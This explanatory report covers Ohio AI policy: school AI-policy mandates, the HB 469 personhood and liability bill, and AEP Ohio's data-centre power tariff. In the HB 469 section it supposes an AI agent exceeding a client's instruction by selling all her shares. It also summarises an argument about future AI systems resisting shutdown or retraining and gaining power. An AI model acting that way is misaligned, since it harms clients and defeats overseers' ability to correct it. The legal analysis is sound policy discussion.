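# Ohio's AI policy: the AI personhood bill, school AI policies, data-centre power charges and Intel's delayed factory

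## Who makes AI policy in Ohio, and what schools must do

Several parts of government make AI policy in Ohio, a Midwestern US state of about 12 million people. The General Assembly, a legislature with a House and a Senate, passes laws and a two-year budget. The governor signs or vetoes bills and runs the state agencies. One agency, the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce, issues guidance to public schools, which local boards govern. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) regulates utilities and approves their charges.

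As of December 2026, these measures differ in legal force. House Bill 96 (HB 96), the budget for fiscal years 2026 and 2027, is law and requires every public school district to adopt an AI policy. A PUCO order governs what data centres pay the utility AEP Ohio for reserved power. House Bill 469 (HB 469), which would deny AI systems legal personhood, is a proposal and will lapse at the end of December unless the General Assembly passes it first. Intel's delayed chip factory in New Albany is a private project with public funding.

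Two Republicans started most of the state's work on AI: Governor Mike DeWine and Jon Husted, his lieutenant governor until January 2025, when DeWine appointed him to the US Senate. On 3 November 2026 voters elected Democrats as governor and to Husted's Senate seat. Amy Acton, a physician, beat Vivek Ramaswamy for governor, becoming the first Democrat to win the office in 20 years and the first woman elected to it (Salem News, 2026, *Democrat Amy Acton defeats Vivek Ramaswamy in Ohio governor's race*). She led by 50.7 percent to 46 with 81 percent of votes counted (Skinner, 2026, *Amy Acton beats Vivek Ramaswamy, defying GOP attack ad*). Sherrod Brown beat Husted, leading by 48.5 percent to 46.6 with 88 percent counted (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances*). Acton takes office in January 2027.

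### From advice to a legal duty

The earliest of the DeWine administration's AI measures, probably from December 2023, is the State of Ohio administrative policy on AI, which binds state agencies. It puts their AI projects under an AI Council, sets security and privacy requirements, and requires employees to be trained before they use AI at work. Agencies must also monitor their systems for bias and poor data. The policy covers companies only as vendors to the state and does not cover schools.

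The state began by offering schools advice on AI. In February 2024 InnovateOhio, the technology office that Husted led, and the nonprofit The AI Education Project (aiEDU) published an optional AI toolkit for schools. According to the Dayton Daily News article *Ohio schools have until July to adopt AI policy*, it included introductory material on how AI works, sample tools, a discussion of ethics, classroom activities and a 10-week project course. Husted's case for the toolkit was largely economic, as he wanted students to know AI before they entered the workforce.

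Husted then convened a coalition of educators, businesses, nonprofits and state officials to write a strategy. The education department's web page *AI in Education Requirements* (2025) dates that work to May 2024, while the department's later documents date the strategy to November 2024. The coalition probably did the work in spring and published the strategy in autumn. It recommended that each district form an AI workgroup, establish a policy and train its staff, but again districts did not have to do so.

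DeWine went further in March 2026, when he called for legal tools against technology companies. His call does not impose any duty on the companies, which would require a statute.

Ohio's requirement that schools adopt an AI policy became law in the summer of 2025 through HB 96, which added a section to the Ohio Revised Code, the state's collected statutes. *Section 3301.24 Artificial intelligence policy* (2025) is four sentences long and took effect on 30 September 2025. It required the education department to develop a model policy on "appropriate use of artificial intelligence by students and staff for educational purposes" by 31 December 2025. It also required each school district, community school (Ohio's name for a charter school) and STEM school (a public school specialising in science and technology) to adopt a policy on the use of AI by 1 July 2026. The section does not mention private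 schools, so it does not apply to them.

The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce announced its model policy on 30 December 2025, a day before its deadline. Districts can use the model as written or adapt it, according to a notice to schools a week later, *Department releases model policy for artificial intelligence in education* (2026). A board can also write its own policy from scratch, because the statute provides only that a district "may" adopt the model.

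Boards have used all of these routes. One Ohio educational service center, a regional body that supports districts, adapted the state's text lightly. Its policy, *Artificial Intelligence ("AI")*, is on the site of Neola, a company that supplies school boards with policy texts. It repeats the state's paragraph on privacy almost word for word and adds the numbers of the center's own policies on student records and data breaches. Section 3301.24 does not name service centers either, so this one may well have gone further than it had to. Mad River Local Schools, near Dayton, wrote its own playbook, which sorts uses into appropriate and inappropriate and lists the approved tools. In *Ohio becomes first state to require AI policies in public schools*, superintendent Chad Wyen told WHIO-TV that the district had spent about three years on the playbook, including three drafting sessions with the county's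 service center.

A board must vote in an open meeting on whichever text it picks. The law firm KJK explains in *Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026) that most Ohio boards introduce a policy at one meeting, leave time for comment and vote at a later one, though this practice comes from board bylaws rather than statute. Changing the policy later takes the same kind of vote, so a board that copied the first version of the template will not get any revisions unless it votes again. Chris Woolard, the education department's chief integration officer, told a meeting that the department fully expects to revise the template, according to Government Technology.

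### One essay under the model policy

The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's template, *AI in Education* (2025), is five pages long, and much of it is general. A hypothetical case makes its practical rules easier to see. Suppose a tenth-grade history teacher assigns an essay on Ohio's canals and wants to let students use a chatbot.

The template forbids any tool that the district has not approved, so teachers cannot choose a chatbot on their own. Before approving a tool, the district must vet its encryption, access controls and data use, and the tool should access only the data it needs. The district must also consider cost, accessibility and fit with its teaching goals, and the vendor must comply with district standards and with state and federal law. Students must meet any minimum age in the chatbot's terms of service. Assignments may not require a tool that the district cannot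 provide, which protects students whose families will not pay for a subscription.

For assignments, teachers are responsible for stating what AI use they accept, on which kinds of work, and how students should reference it. They should also consider how AI affects what they are trying to assess. The template offers no method for this, so teachers must use their own judgement. For example, if an essay is meant to show whether students can build an argument, using a chatbot's outline would undermine the assessment. The teacher might have students outline by hand in class and allow the chatbot only for comments on a draft.

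A student may then brainstorm with the chatbot or ask it for feedback. AI-generated work "must not replace student work", and the student must check the chatbot's output and cite it in the class's citation style, such as APA or MLA. So a student may ask for three possible causes of the canals' decline, check them against the textbook and cite the exchange, but may not paste in two generated paragraphs as their own.

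The template is less clear about grammar checkers. Its definition of generative AI excludes autocomplete and grammar suggestions, but its ban on unapproved tools covers any "AI tool", a broader term that could easily include a grammar checker. A district that copies the template would do well to clarify whether the ban covers grammar checkers before a dispute with a student arises.

If the teacher suspects the pasted paragraphs, the template gives little guidance beyond stating that the district "should specify procedures" for investigating misuse, in line with its existing rules on academic integrity. It doesn't mention AI detectors, the programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, and KJK counts this omission among the most serious gaps. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), a paper by Weixin Liang and colleagues that KJK cites, found that detectors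 wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of English-test essays by non-native writers. That figure may not hold for current detectors, but KJK's advice to rely on drafts, revision history and writing done in class still seems sound, because these show how a student produced the work.

The template also covers teachers' own use of AI. Staff must follow the state's code of conduct for licensed educators and model acceptable use, and the privacy rules apply to them as well as to students. A teacher who pastes a pupil's special education plan into a free chatbot for help with lesson planning would breach the approved-tools rule. The teacher might also put the district in breach of the federal student privacy law, FERPA, which lets a school share records with a vendor only under the school's direct control. In KJK's reading, consumer chatbots' standard terms do not meet that test. Columbus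 City Schools, which adopted its policy on 31 March 2026, addresses this by making Microsoft Copilot its main AI service. It has no agreement that would permit the use of consumer ChatGPT for student data.

KJK's sharpest criticism concerns students with disabilities. In *William A. v. Clarksville-Montgomery County School System* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers Ohio held that a school system had denied a dyslexic student the appropriate education that federal law guarantees. He had graduated with a 3.4 grade average. To write papers, he dictated topics to his computer, had a program like ChatGPT write the text and ran the results through Grammarly. The court found that such aids did his work for him and left him unable to read. If our history class has a dyslexic student, a permissive assignment sheet could contribute to the same outcome. The template only gives special education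 staff a place on the AI workgroup and suggests that districts review their special education policies.

KJK sells advice on these policies, so it has a reason to find gaps. But the court's decision binds Ohio districts whatever their AI policy contains, and a short state template was unlikely to settle disability law. The practical risk is that a board adopts a policy and assumes it has nothing more to do.

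### What the law leaves out

Section 3301.24 does not require schools to teach AI or use it. It does not list the topics a policy must cover or set a standard of quality, so a single paragraph would arguably satisfy it. It sets no penalty for a district that misses the deadline, and forcing a board to act would presumably take a court order.

In the same budget, the General Assembly was more prescriptive about mobile phones than about AI. HB 96 required districts to ban phones during the school day, with exceptions for certain health and disability needs, but required only that they have a policy on AI.

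Adopting the state template can therefore commit a district to more than the law requires. The template makes it board policy to build "AI literacy for all students and educators" and to work AI into relevant parts of the curriculum. It also sets up the standing workgroup and calls for regular AI updates to families. Section 3301.24 provides no way to check whether a board that adopts the template keeps these commitments.

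The state also does not collect information on how schools use AI. DeWine's and the Senate's versions of the budget would have permitted the education department to gather this data from schools. A conference committee amendment, as the Ohio Legislative Service Commission drafted it, deleted that permission, and the enacted section lacks it. The Dayton Daily News wrongly reported that the legislature had directed the department to collect the data, when even the earlier versions would only have permitted it.

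So there are no state findings on AI use in schools, and there appears to be no statewide count of the districts that met the July deadline. Local reporting shows that districts started from different points. When the Dayton Daily News reviewed boards in its area after the budget passed, it found that many had no AI policy. Eight did, including Beavercreek, Xenia and Northmont. Dayton Public Schools had none, though it had just authorised the purchase of AI tools for a new alternative school. A year later, weeks before the deadline, the board of Beaver Local School District in eastern Ohio was still discussing the requirement, according to Morning Journal's *Beaver Local school board discusses requirements on AI, cybersecurity* (2026). By late September, Haq (2026), in *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?*, found each district applying the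 rule in its own way. These reports don't give a compliance rate. My guess is that most districts complied, but I base that only on the fact that copying the template takes one or two board meetings.

For community colleges, Section 381.165 of HB 96 instead creates a pilot programme of five competitive grants of $100,000 in each fiscal year, or $1 million over the two years. The House proposed the grants, the Senate's version left them out, and the conference committee restored them, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission text of the amendment. Colleges may spend the money on AI courses within credential programmes, staff training, hardware and software, AI in their own administration, or a contractor who does any of these. Preference goes to colleges with a track record in AI, which probably favours those that need the help least. The state's chancellor of higher education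 must monitor each recipient and, when the programme ends, report to the General Assembly with recommendations.

The Ohio Department of Higher Education's *AI Integration in Community Colleges* (2025) set the terms for the first year's awards. The call for the second round, *AI Integration in Community Colleges Grant Program* (2026), ran from 16 March to 15 April 2026. One recipient, Clark State College in Springfield, says in *Clark State awarded $100,000 AI Grant* that it plans to put AI into general education courses, including some that high school students can take for college credit. At this scale the programme can pay for pilots at a handful of colleges.

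### Whether Ohio was first

Tennessee required schools to adopt AI policies before Ohio did. Its Public Chapter 550 took effect on 11 March 2024, more than 18 months before Ohio's section. The law requires every local board of education, charter school governing body and public higher education institution to adopt a policy on AI use by students, teachers and staff, according to the Tennessee Department of Education's *2024 Legislative Report* (2024). WHIO-TV, KJK and Tech & Learning's *Ohio Is the First State to Mandate School Districts Have a Formal AI Policy* wrongly call Ohio the first state with such a requirement.

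Tennessee's law is also stricter than Ohio's. *Tenn. Code § 49-13-118* (2024) required charter schools to have their policies in place by the 2024–25 school year. By 1 July each year, they must send the state their policy and an account of how they will enforce it. District boards have a similar reporting duty, according to Education Commission of the States' *State Artificial Intelligence AI Guidelines* (2026). Tennessee's education department can therefore check which schools have complied from the submissions it receives, while Ohio's department has no such records.

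Tennessee's mandate concerns AI used for instruction and assignments, while Ohio's covers "the use of artificial intelligence" without that limit. This difference seems to me too small to support the claim that Ohio was first, since both laws require school boards to adopt AI policies. Arkansas also passed a mandate in 2025, which applies to school districts and other public bodies and requires an authorised human employee to make any final decision. Axios' *Ohio schools must set AI policies by mid-2026* (2025) was right at the time to call Ohio "one of the first states" to require school AI policies.

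Idaho and Virginia followed in 2026, and both tie local policy more closely to the state. Idaho's education department must write a statewide framework for generative AI alongside the local policies. Virginia's school boards must adopt and enforce policies consistent with state guidance, and its education department must compile information on how schools use AI for teaching. Ohio's conference committee struck out a similar requirement.

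## House Bill 469: who would answer for harm done by an AI system

The proposed HB 469 would bar AI systems from legal personhood, the status that lets an entity hold rights and duties, own property, and sue or be sued. Humans and corporations both have this status. Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican from Licking County, introduced the bill on 23 September 2025. On 1 October the House sent it to the Technology and Innovation Committee, which Claggett chairs.

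Claggett's main worry is that people will blame software for what they did with it. He wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", as Evans (2025) reports in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*. He also backs the bill on religious grounds, because he believes humans bear the image of God and machines do not, however well they imitate humans. The bill's liability rules would affect far more people than its ban on marriage to chatbots, which the talk-show host Stephen Colbert mocked.

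### The text of the bill

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* has twelve sections, 1357.01 to 1357.12. It defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning or problem solving, and that produces outputs by computation. The definition includes rules-based logic, so it covers programs that few people would call AI. Cory Scott, who heads the Center for Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection at Cleveland State University, told the committee that spellcheck and GPS navigation would qualify. The same committee has worked on a narrower definition in the Ohio Right to Compute bill, *Am. H. B. No. 392*, which covers only systems that use machine learning or similar technologies to infer outputs from inputs.

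Section 1357.02 declares AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes" under Ohio law, denies them any form of personhood and bars treating them as conscious or self-aware. Under the next three sections, an AI system could not marry a human or another AI system, serve as a company's officer, director or manager, or own property. Any such marriage or appointment would be void. Whatever an AI system earns or makes would belong to "the person responsible" for its development, deployment or operation. Those may be three different parties, and the bill has no rule for choosing among them.

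To see how the liability rules would work, suppose an investment adviser in Dayton runs an AI agent, built by a software company, that carries out clients' instructions. A client tells it to move a tenth of her savings into cash. The agent sells all her shares, prices rise before anyone notices, and buying the shares back costs her an extra $40,000.

She could not recover the money from the agent, because section 1357.08 voids any attempt to hold an AI system liable. Section 1357.06 puts responsibility for any direct or indirect harm on "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI". An "owner" is anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates a system, so the adviser counts as an owner and would most likely pay. Some press accounts got this rule wrong. Signal Ohio reported that developers would be responsible for all harm, and Evans reported that the user or the developer would be.

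The adviser could still argue that others are responsible. The bill's definition of "owner" includes whoever creates a system, so the software company is an owner as well as a developer. The bill never defines "user", so the adviser could also argue that the client, who typed the instruction, directed the agent and must bear her own loss. A court would probably reject that argument, but the bill's wording allows it.

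The bill also leaves unclear whether the adviser must have been careless to be liable. Section 1357.06 does not require fault, which suggests strict liability. But under section 1357.07, owners must keep proper oversight of systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to do so "may constitute negligence". That provision would add little if owners had to pay for all harm anyway.

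Now suppose the agent sold everything because of a design defect. The adviser would still be responsible, and the client could also sue the software company if the defect was a direct enough cause of her loss. However, the bill ties this claim to "principles of product liability". Ohio's product liability statute covers tangible goods and does not count purely financial loss as harm, so the claim might well fail. The client could instead sue the company as an owner, arguing that it created the agent. If that argument succeeded, it would undo much of the bill's protection for developers, who are otherwise liable for a customer's misuse only if they were negligent or the design was defective.

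Under section 1357.10, selling the agent as "aligned", "ethically trained" or "value locked" would not by itself excuse the company from liability for harm. Owners would have to show that their safeguards match the level of potential harm.

If the software company had no money, the client might turn to its parent company. Section 1357.11 protects parents, controlling entities and "key stakeholders" unless the plaintiff proves at least one of the following:

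- someone deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying damages
- a corporate structure served to obscure or deflect liability
- the parent directly controlled decisions about the AI while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies

Ohio courts ordinarily hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary only on proof of complete control, fraud or similar illegality committed through that control, and a resulting loss. The bill would probably make parent companies easier to hold liable, because any one of its conditions is enough, even though it reads like a protection for them.

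Section 1357.12 requires owners or developers to notify "the relevant authorities" promptly after an incident that causes significant bodily harm, death or major property damage. A $40,000 trading loss probably would not count. The bill does not identify the authorities, name an agency to enforce any of its duties or set a penalty for breaking them. As Strohacker (2025) notes in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, it also defines "emergent properties" as behaviour that a system's creators did not specifically program, but never uses the term. A rule on emergent behaviour would have been useful, since the software company might well argue that nobody designed the agent to sell everything.

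The legislature's budget analysts expect the bill to have no direct cost to the state. Meeker (2025) adds in *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* that it may make cases of AI harm somewhat easier for courts to decide. That seems optimistic while the bill leaves "user" undefined and lets one company be both owner and developer.

### Testimony for and against

The committee heard Claggett on 21 October 2025, two supporters on 4 November, and one opponent and two neutral witnesses on 13 November, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page.

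Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, supported the liability rules. He argued that without them a corporation could deploy an AI agent, let it cause financial or physical harm and then disclaim responsibility. Evans says the marriage ban is meant to keep AI tools from making financial or medical decisions for a human spouse. But people can hand over such decisions by power of attorney without marrying, and the bill has no section on powers of attorney.

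John Crisp, founder of the Toledo company FalconForge AI, also supported the bill but wanted it to go further. He called for mandatory audit trails that record which human made which decision, when, and on what data, according to The Blade's *Lawmakers seek to ban AI models that encourage physical harm* (2025). In the adviser's case, such a record could show whether the client's wording or the adviser's settings led to the sale. HB 469 does not require one. Such a requirement would probably suit Crisp's company, which builds systems meant to keep their reasoning legible to humans.

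TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, opposed the bill. It objected that the definition of AI could cover almost any data-driven or rules-based software, and that the liability rules posed "an existential risk" to developers. The second claim looks exaggerated if developers answer only for defects and negligence, but much less so if courts treat every developer as an owner. TechNet also argued that product liability law already deals with defective design. Scott disagreed, because software is generally not tangible property. Scott seems right about the statute, although people can still sue software companies for ordinary negligence.

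Scott was broadly sympathetic to the bill and suggested changes. He said lawmakers could extend product liability to software, but warned that this would significantly burden any software company and could be prohibitive for open-source developers, who publish their code for anyone to use. He asked lawmakers to exempt those developers. He also found the duty to "prioritize" safety too abstract and preferred a requirement that companies disclose how they had modelled risk during development.

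Scott's last suggestion was to replace "sentience" with "consciousness", because animals are sentient but people do not regard them as rational decision makers. The change would make little practical difference, since section 1357.02 already denies that AI systems have either. Legal personhood also does not depend on having feelings, as corporations have it and animals do not. Ohio could therefore deny AI systems personhood without ruling on whether they feel anything.

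### Whether AI should have any legal standing

In *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, Alexander and Simon (2025) agree that today's AI systems are probably not conscious and that people should not be able to marry chatbots. Their main objection is that whether a machine has feelings is a question of fact, but under HB 469 no test result could change the legal answer. By contrast, the model US law on brain death relies on scientific indicators that experts review and update. Alexander and Simon also worry that the bill might stop a veteran with an AI-driven artificial limb from marrying. This is less persuasive, since the limb would be the AI system and the veteran would still be a natural person.

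Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, makes a similar case in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate put the odds of AI having inner experience of some kind within ten years at 25 to 30 percent. Rost proposes that laws like Ohio's should expire after ten years unless lawmakers renew them, or that a new assessment by a body such as the National Academies should trigger a review.

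Rost overstates the problem when he writes that these laws close the question permanently, because a legislature can repeal its own statutes. His better argument is that institutions take cues from the law. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using funds to promote gun control. It did not ban research on gun violence, yet funding for that research fell by 96 percent. HB 469 has nothing to do with research budgets, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, an expiry date on the nonsentience declaration alone would leave all the liability rules in place, so Claggett seems to have little to lose by accepting one.

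A more practical worry is that some victims would have nobody to sue. *Open Letter to Ohio House Reps*, which a critic of the bill emailed to committee members and posted online, describes an AI agent whose deployer is anonymous or has died. If the agent harmed Ohioans, they could not sue it under HB 469, even if it controlled enough Bitcoin to compensate them, admitted fault and agreed to pay.

A commenter replied that victims could sue the dead deployer's estate, and that an anonymous deployer is like the unknown author of a computer virus, which makes the case an unsolved crime. The letter's author countered that an agent, unlike a virus, can offer to pay its victims. But an agent willing to pay does not need a court order, and an unwilling one could keep the keys to its Bitcoin. The gap also exists without the bill, because no court has yet recognised an AI system as a person, but HB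 469 would stop Ohio's courts from closing it.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that giving some rights to future AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals could protect people. If the law treats such a system purely as property, humans can switch it off or retrain it at will, so it has little to lose by resisting. Humans who expect resistance then have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. Rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages would let the two sides trade, and the prospect of further trade would give both a reason to keep the peace.

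HB 469 would rule out this approach in Ohio. But the argument works only if AI systems care about what they can gain from trade and courts can enforce bargains against them. Allowing AI systems to own property also carries a risk, because they can accumulate it and gain power as a result.

The best argument for Claggett's position is that personhood could shield companies from liability. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, starts from the fact that shareholders are not usually liable for what their corporation does. If AI systems had the same status, a victim might be able to sue only the system, which normally has no assets. The law could require each system to carry insurance, but nobody knows how much harm to insure against. The law could also let courts hold the system's developer liable, but courts rarely do this to a corporation's shareholders.

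This is a good reason not to copy corporate personhood. It is a weaker reason to reject a narrower status, because limited liability is a separate rule that lawmakers could leave out. An employee is a legal person, for instance, and victims can often still sue the employer. California has avoided the question with a law that, as Kalantry notes, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. A similar rule would give Claggett much of what he wants without ruling on personhood or sentience.

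### Other states

Idaho passed the first US law against AI personhood in 2022. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals, the environment and inanimate objects, and Utah's adds plants, land and weather. Both laws still allow corporations to be legal persons. Kalantry found that legislators in the two states justified the laws by tying personhood to being genetically human, which does not explain why corporations qualify. Claggett's religious argument does not explain this either.

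Ohio's bill would go further than Utah's law because it includes both a declaration on sentience and rules on liability. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers. The case was pending in June 2026, when The Regulatory Review published Rost's article.

Tennessee's legislature had passed a personhood bill, SB 837, by 20 April 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Rost still listed the bill as pending in June, but it is probably law by now, because a Tennessee bill becomes law without the governor's signature unless he vetoes it within about ten days. Oklahoma's House passed HB 3546 by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and a Senate committee approved it in April. Oklahoma's session ended in May, and it is unclear whether the bill passed before then.

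Members of both parties have proposed such bills. In September 2026 Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat in Kentucky's House, proposed one under which AI could not be considered a person or used to avoid criminal liability, as James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

### Why the bill stalled

After the third hearing, Claggett promised amendments, above all to the definition of AI. Later that month, he told State Affairs that his committee had about 15 AI measures before it and that many would eventually get out of committee (*Ohio legislators slam latest federal threat to curtail state AI laws*, 2025). As of 12 February 2026, HB 469 was one of several AI bills still in their first committee, none with more than three hearings, according to the Statehouse News Bureau's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026).

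Federal pressure was part of the reason. In mid-2025 the US Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but House Republicans revived the idea that autumn. Claggett was one of 280 state lawmakers who signed a letter against it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and threatens to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to WCPO's *Why Ohio doesn't have any artificial intelligence regulations*.

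Trump's executive order cannot repeal state laws, but it made new ones riskier to pass. The Justice Department has since joined a legal challenge to Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Louis Blessing, a Republican state senator, and Christine Cockley, a Democratic representative, introduced resolutions against the order. WDTN's *Ohio lawmakers push back on White House AI resolution* (2025) reports that the Ohio Chamber of Commerce shared the president's concern about a patchwork of state laws.

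When WCPO asked House Speaker Matt Huffman in spring 2026 why no AI bill had moved, he cited Washington's power over interstate commerce and lawmakers' difficulty understanding the technology. The second reason may matter more. Senate Bill 163 would outlaw AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which Trump's order would probably leave alone. Prosecutors supported the bill and no one publicly opposed it, yet it stalled over who could sue, according to Evans (2026), in *The question of who has standing to sue is holding up Ohio*.

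Claggett's committee took up other AI bills in early 2026. It approved the Right to Compute bill, HB 392, which would stop state agencies and local governments from restricting lawful computing, including AI, unless the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The bill would also require operators of AI that controls critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. In March the committee held a second hearing on HB 628, which would let AI companies volunteer for outside verification. HB 524, which has not passed either, would allow penalties of up to $50,000 per violation for AI models that encourage self-harm or violence. As chair, Claggett could presumably have given HB 469 another hearing, so he may have lacked either the votes or a draft that resolved the critics' objections.

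Ohio appears to have had no law on AI likenesses in spring 2026, despite one report that such a law took effect that March. HB 185, which would let people own their image and seek damages for malicious deepfakes, was still stalled when WCPO covered it that spring. *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that the state still had no substantial AI regulation.

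HB 469 seems not to have advanced. In August 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* committee page still listed only the three hearings, and there is no sign of a vote since. To become law, the bill would have to pass the committee and both chambers before the session ends this month, and then get past the governor. Claggett or another member could reintroduce it in January, when a Democratic governor takes office.

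## What AEP Ohio charges data centres for reserved power

A utility builds power lines and substations to match the capacity its customers reserve. If a customer reserves 100 megawatts (MW) but uses only half, or closes its site, other customers may end up paying for the unused capacity. According to AMP and Buckeye Power's *Joint brief on settlement of AEP data center tariff proceeding* (2025), data centres in AEP's territory could conceivably lead to $10 billion of new transmission lines. AMP and Buckeye Power represent municipal and co-operative utilities, whose customers would share that cost with AEP Ohio's customers.

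PUCO's tariff, a published schedule of charges and conditions, makes large new data centres pay for most of the capacity they reserve, whether they use it or not.

### From moratorium to order

In March 2023 AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centres in central Ohio, the area around Columbus where Intel is building its factory. Data centres there used about 600 MW, Utility Dive reported in May 2024, and AEP Ohio had agreed to connect another 4,400 MW by 2030. The existing transmission system could handle that much. But companies had inquired about a further 30,000 MW, roughly three times the peak demand of all AEP Ohio's customers together.

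On 14 May 2024 AEP Ohio asked PUCO for a separate data-centre tariff. Data centres would pay a monthly minimum demand charge based on 90 percent of their contract capacity, even if they drew less power. The general business tariff set this share at 60 percent. For cryptocurrency mines in movable units, some of which had already come to AEP Ohio's territory and left, it would be 95 percent.

The parties then split into two camps, and each filed its own settlement. PUCO (2025) lists 13 signatories to the first, dated 10 October 2024, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta's affiliate Sidecat, the Data Center Coalition and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association Energy Group. AEP Ohio did not sign it, and on 23 October filed a rival settlement joined by PUCO's staff, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel (the state office that represents households), the Ohio Energy Group, Walmart and Ohio Partners for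 Affordable Energy. Manufacturers were on both sides, since AEP, the utility's parent company, describes the Ohio Energy Group as a manufacturing coalition.

PUCO adopted AEP Ohio's settlement on 9 July 2025 in case 24-508-EL-ATA. The vote was 5–0, according to PUCO's *Minutes of the Commission Meeting* (2025). The commissioners made only a minor change, to the collateral rules, and ordered AEP Ohio to end its moratorium. The tariff took effect on 23 July.

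### How the minimum works

The tariff's stricter terms apply to new data centres of more than 25 MW and to existing ones that expand by more than 25 MW. AEP Ohio adds together all the new sites that a company and its affiliates own, so splitting a project into smaller sites does not avoid the charge.

The minimum is a share of the power a data centre reserves, though some reports describe it as a share of the electricity it uses. Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*, for example, says data centres pay for 85 percent of their "subscribed electricity usage". Power, measured in kilowatts (kW), is the rate at which a site draws electricity, while energy, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh), is the total it draws over time. AEP Ohio bases the demand charge on the half-hour in each month when a site draws the most power. Data centres pay for their energy separately,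 often to another supplier, and the tariff does not require them to buy a minimum amount.

The 85 percent figure is also a ceiling. Under the September 2026 tariff book from AEP Ohio (2026), a customer with 25 to 75 MW of new capacity has a minimum of 15 MW plus 85 percent of everything above 25 MW. Beyond 75 MW, the minimum is 57.5 MW plus every additional megawatt, until it reaches 85 percent of the total at about 117 MW. The tariff book sets a transmission charge of $6.74 per kW a month for sites that connect at transmission voltage, which gives these minimum charges:

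| Capacity reserved | Minimum billed | Share of capacity | Minimum transmission charge per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 MW | 36.25 MW | 72.5% | $244,325 |
| 75 MW | 57.5 MW | 76.7% | $387,550 |
| 100 MW | 82.5 MW | 82.5% | $556,050 |
| 150 MW | 127.5 MW | 85% | $859,350 |

If a company reserves 100 MW at its only new site and never draws more than 50 MW, AEP Ohio bills it for 82.5 MW, or $556,050 a month. A charge based on its actual peak would be $337,000. Under the old minimum, it would pay for about 60 MW, or $404,000, so the new tariff costs it roughly $152,000 more a month, or $1.8 million a year. *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*, by the law firm Vorys, gives the old minimum as 65 percent, but AEP Ohio's tariff book and a paper AEP wrote for PJM, the regional grid operator, both give it as 60 percent.

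The minimum no longer affects the month's bill once the site's peak reaches 82.5 MW. If the site peaks at 95 MW, the company pays for 95 MW, or $640,300, under both the old and new rules. A single half-hour can set that peak, even if the site is nearly idle for the rest of the month. It can also raise later bills, because the company must pay for at least 85 percent of its highest billed demand over the previous 11 months. After a peak of 100 MW, its minimum rises from 82.5 MW to 85 MW.

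New data centres can take up to four years to reach full capacity. During this time, the minimum is 85 percent of a figure that rises each year, from at least 50 percent of contract capacity in the first year to at least 65 in the second, 80 in the third and 90 in the fourth. For the 100 MW site, the minimum would start at 42.5 MW and reach 76.5 MW in year four. The contract then runs for eight more years, for a total of up to 12. At current rates, the site's minimum transmission charges over those 12 years would total about $73 million.

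AEP Ohio also requires the data-centre company to provide a guarantee or collateral for half of its minimum charges over the whole contract, unless the company has high credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the required collateral. In this example, half of the minimum charges is more than $36 million.

The company can end the contract early only after five years at full capacity, and the exit fee is three years of minimum charges, or about $20 million here. The contract has three years left by then, so leaving would save nothing. Under AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, the company could instead ask the utility to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data centre, but it could not sell that capacity at a profit. A company with its own generators can also reserve less from the start, provided it has equipment that instantly cuts its load if the generators fail.

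The terms are harshest for companies that sign up but never start using power. Unless AEP Ohio agrees otherwise, such a company owes charges on all of its contract capacity for the full initial term. Under a separate agreement, it must also repay the cost of building its local connection if it cancels the project or delays it by more than a year.

Data centres that signed agreements before the tariff took effect keep the lower 60 percent minimum and their existing contract terms. This exemption covers more than two-thirds of the data-centre capacity under contract. AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12,219 MW before PUCO approved the tariff and has since signed 5,642 MW under it, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

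### Whether data centres should have their own tariff

The two settlements differed less on price than on which customers would pay it. The technology companies' side offered a 75 percent minimum, according to AEP, which would have saved the 100 MW site only about $50,000 a month compared with the tariff PUCO chose. Business First reported that their version would have covered customers in any industry requesting more than 50 MW at a single site, but would have excluded projects that existing infrastructure could support.

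The Ohio Manufacturers' Association signed a settlement that could have applied to large factories, but opposed one that applied only to data centres. It seems to have worried more about the precedent than the charge. Its *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff, Opens Door to Discriminatory Tariffs* (2025) describes the tariff as discriminatory and lacking enough evidence, and the association later asked which type of business would be next.

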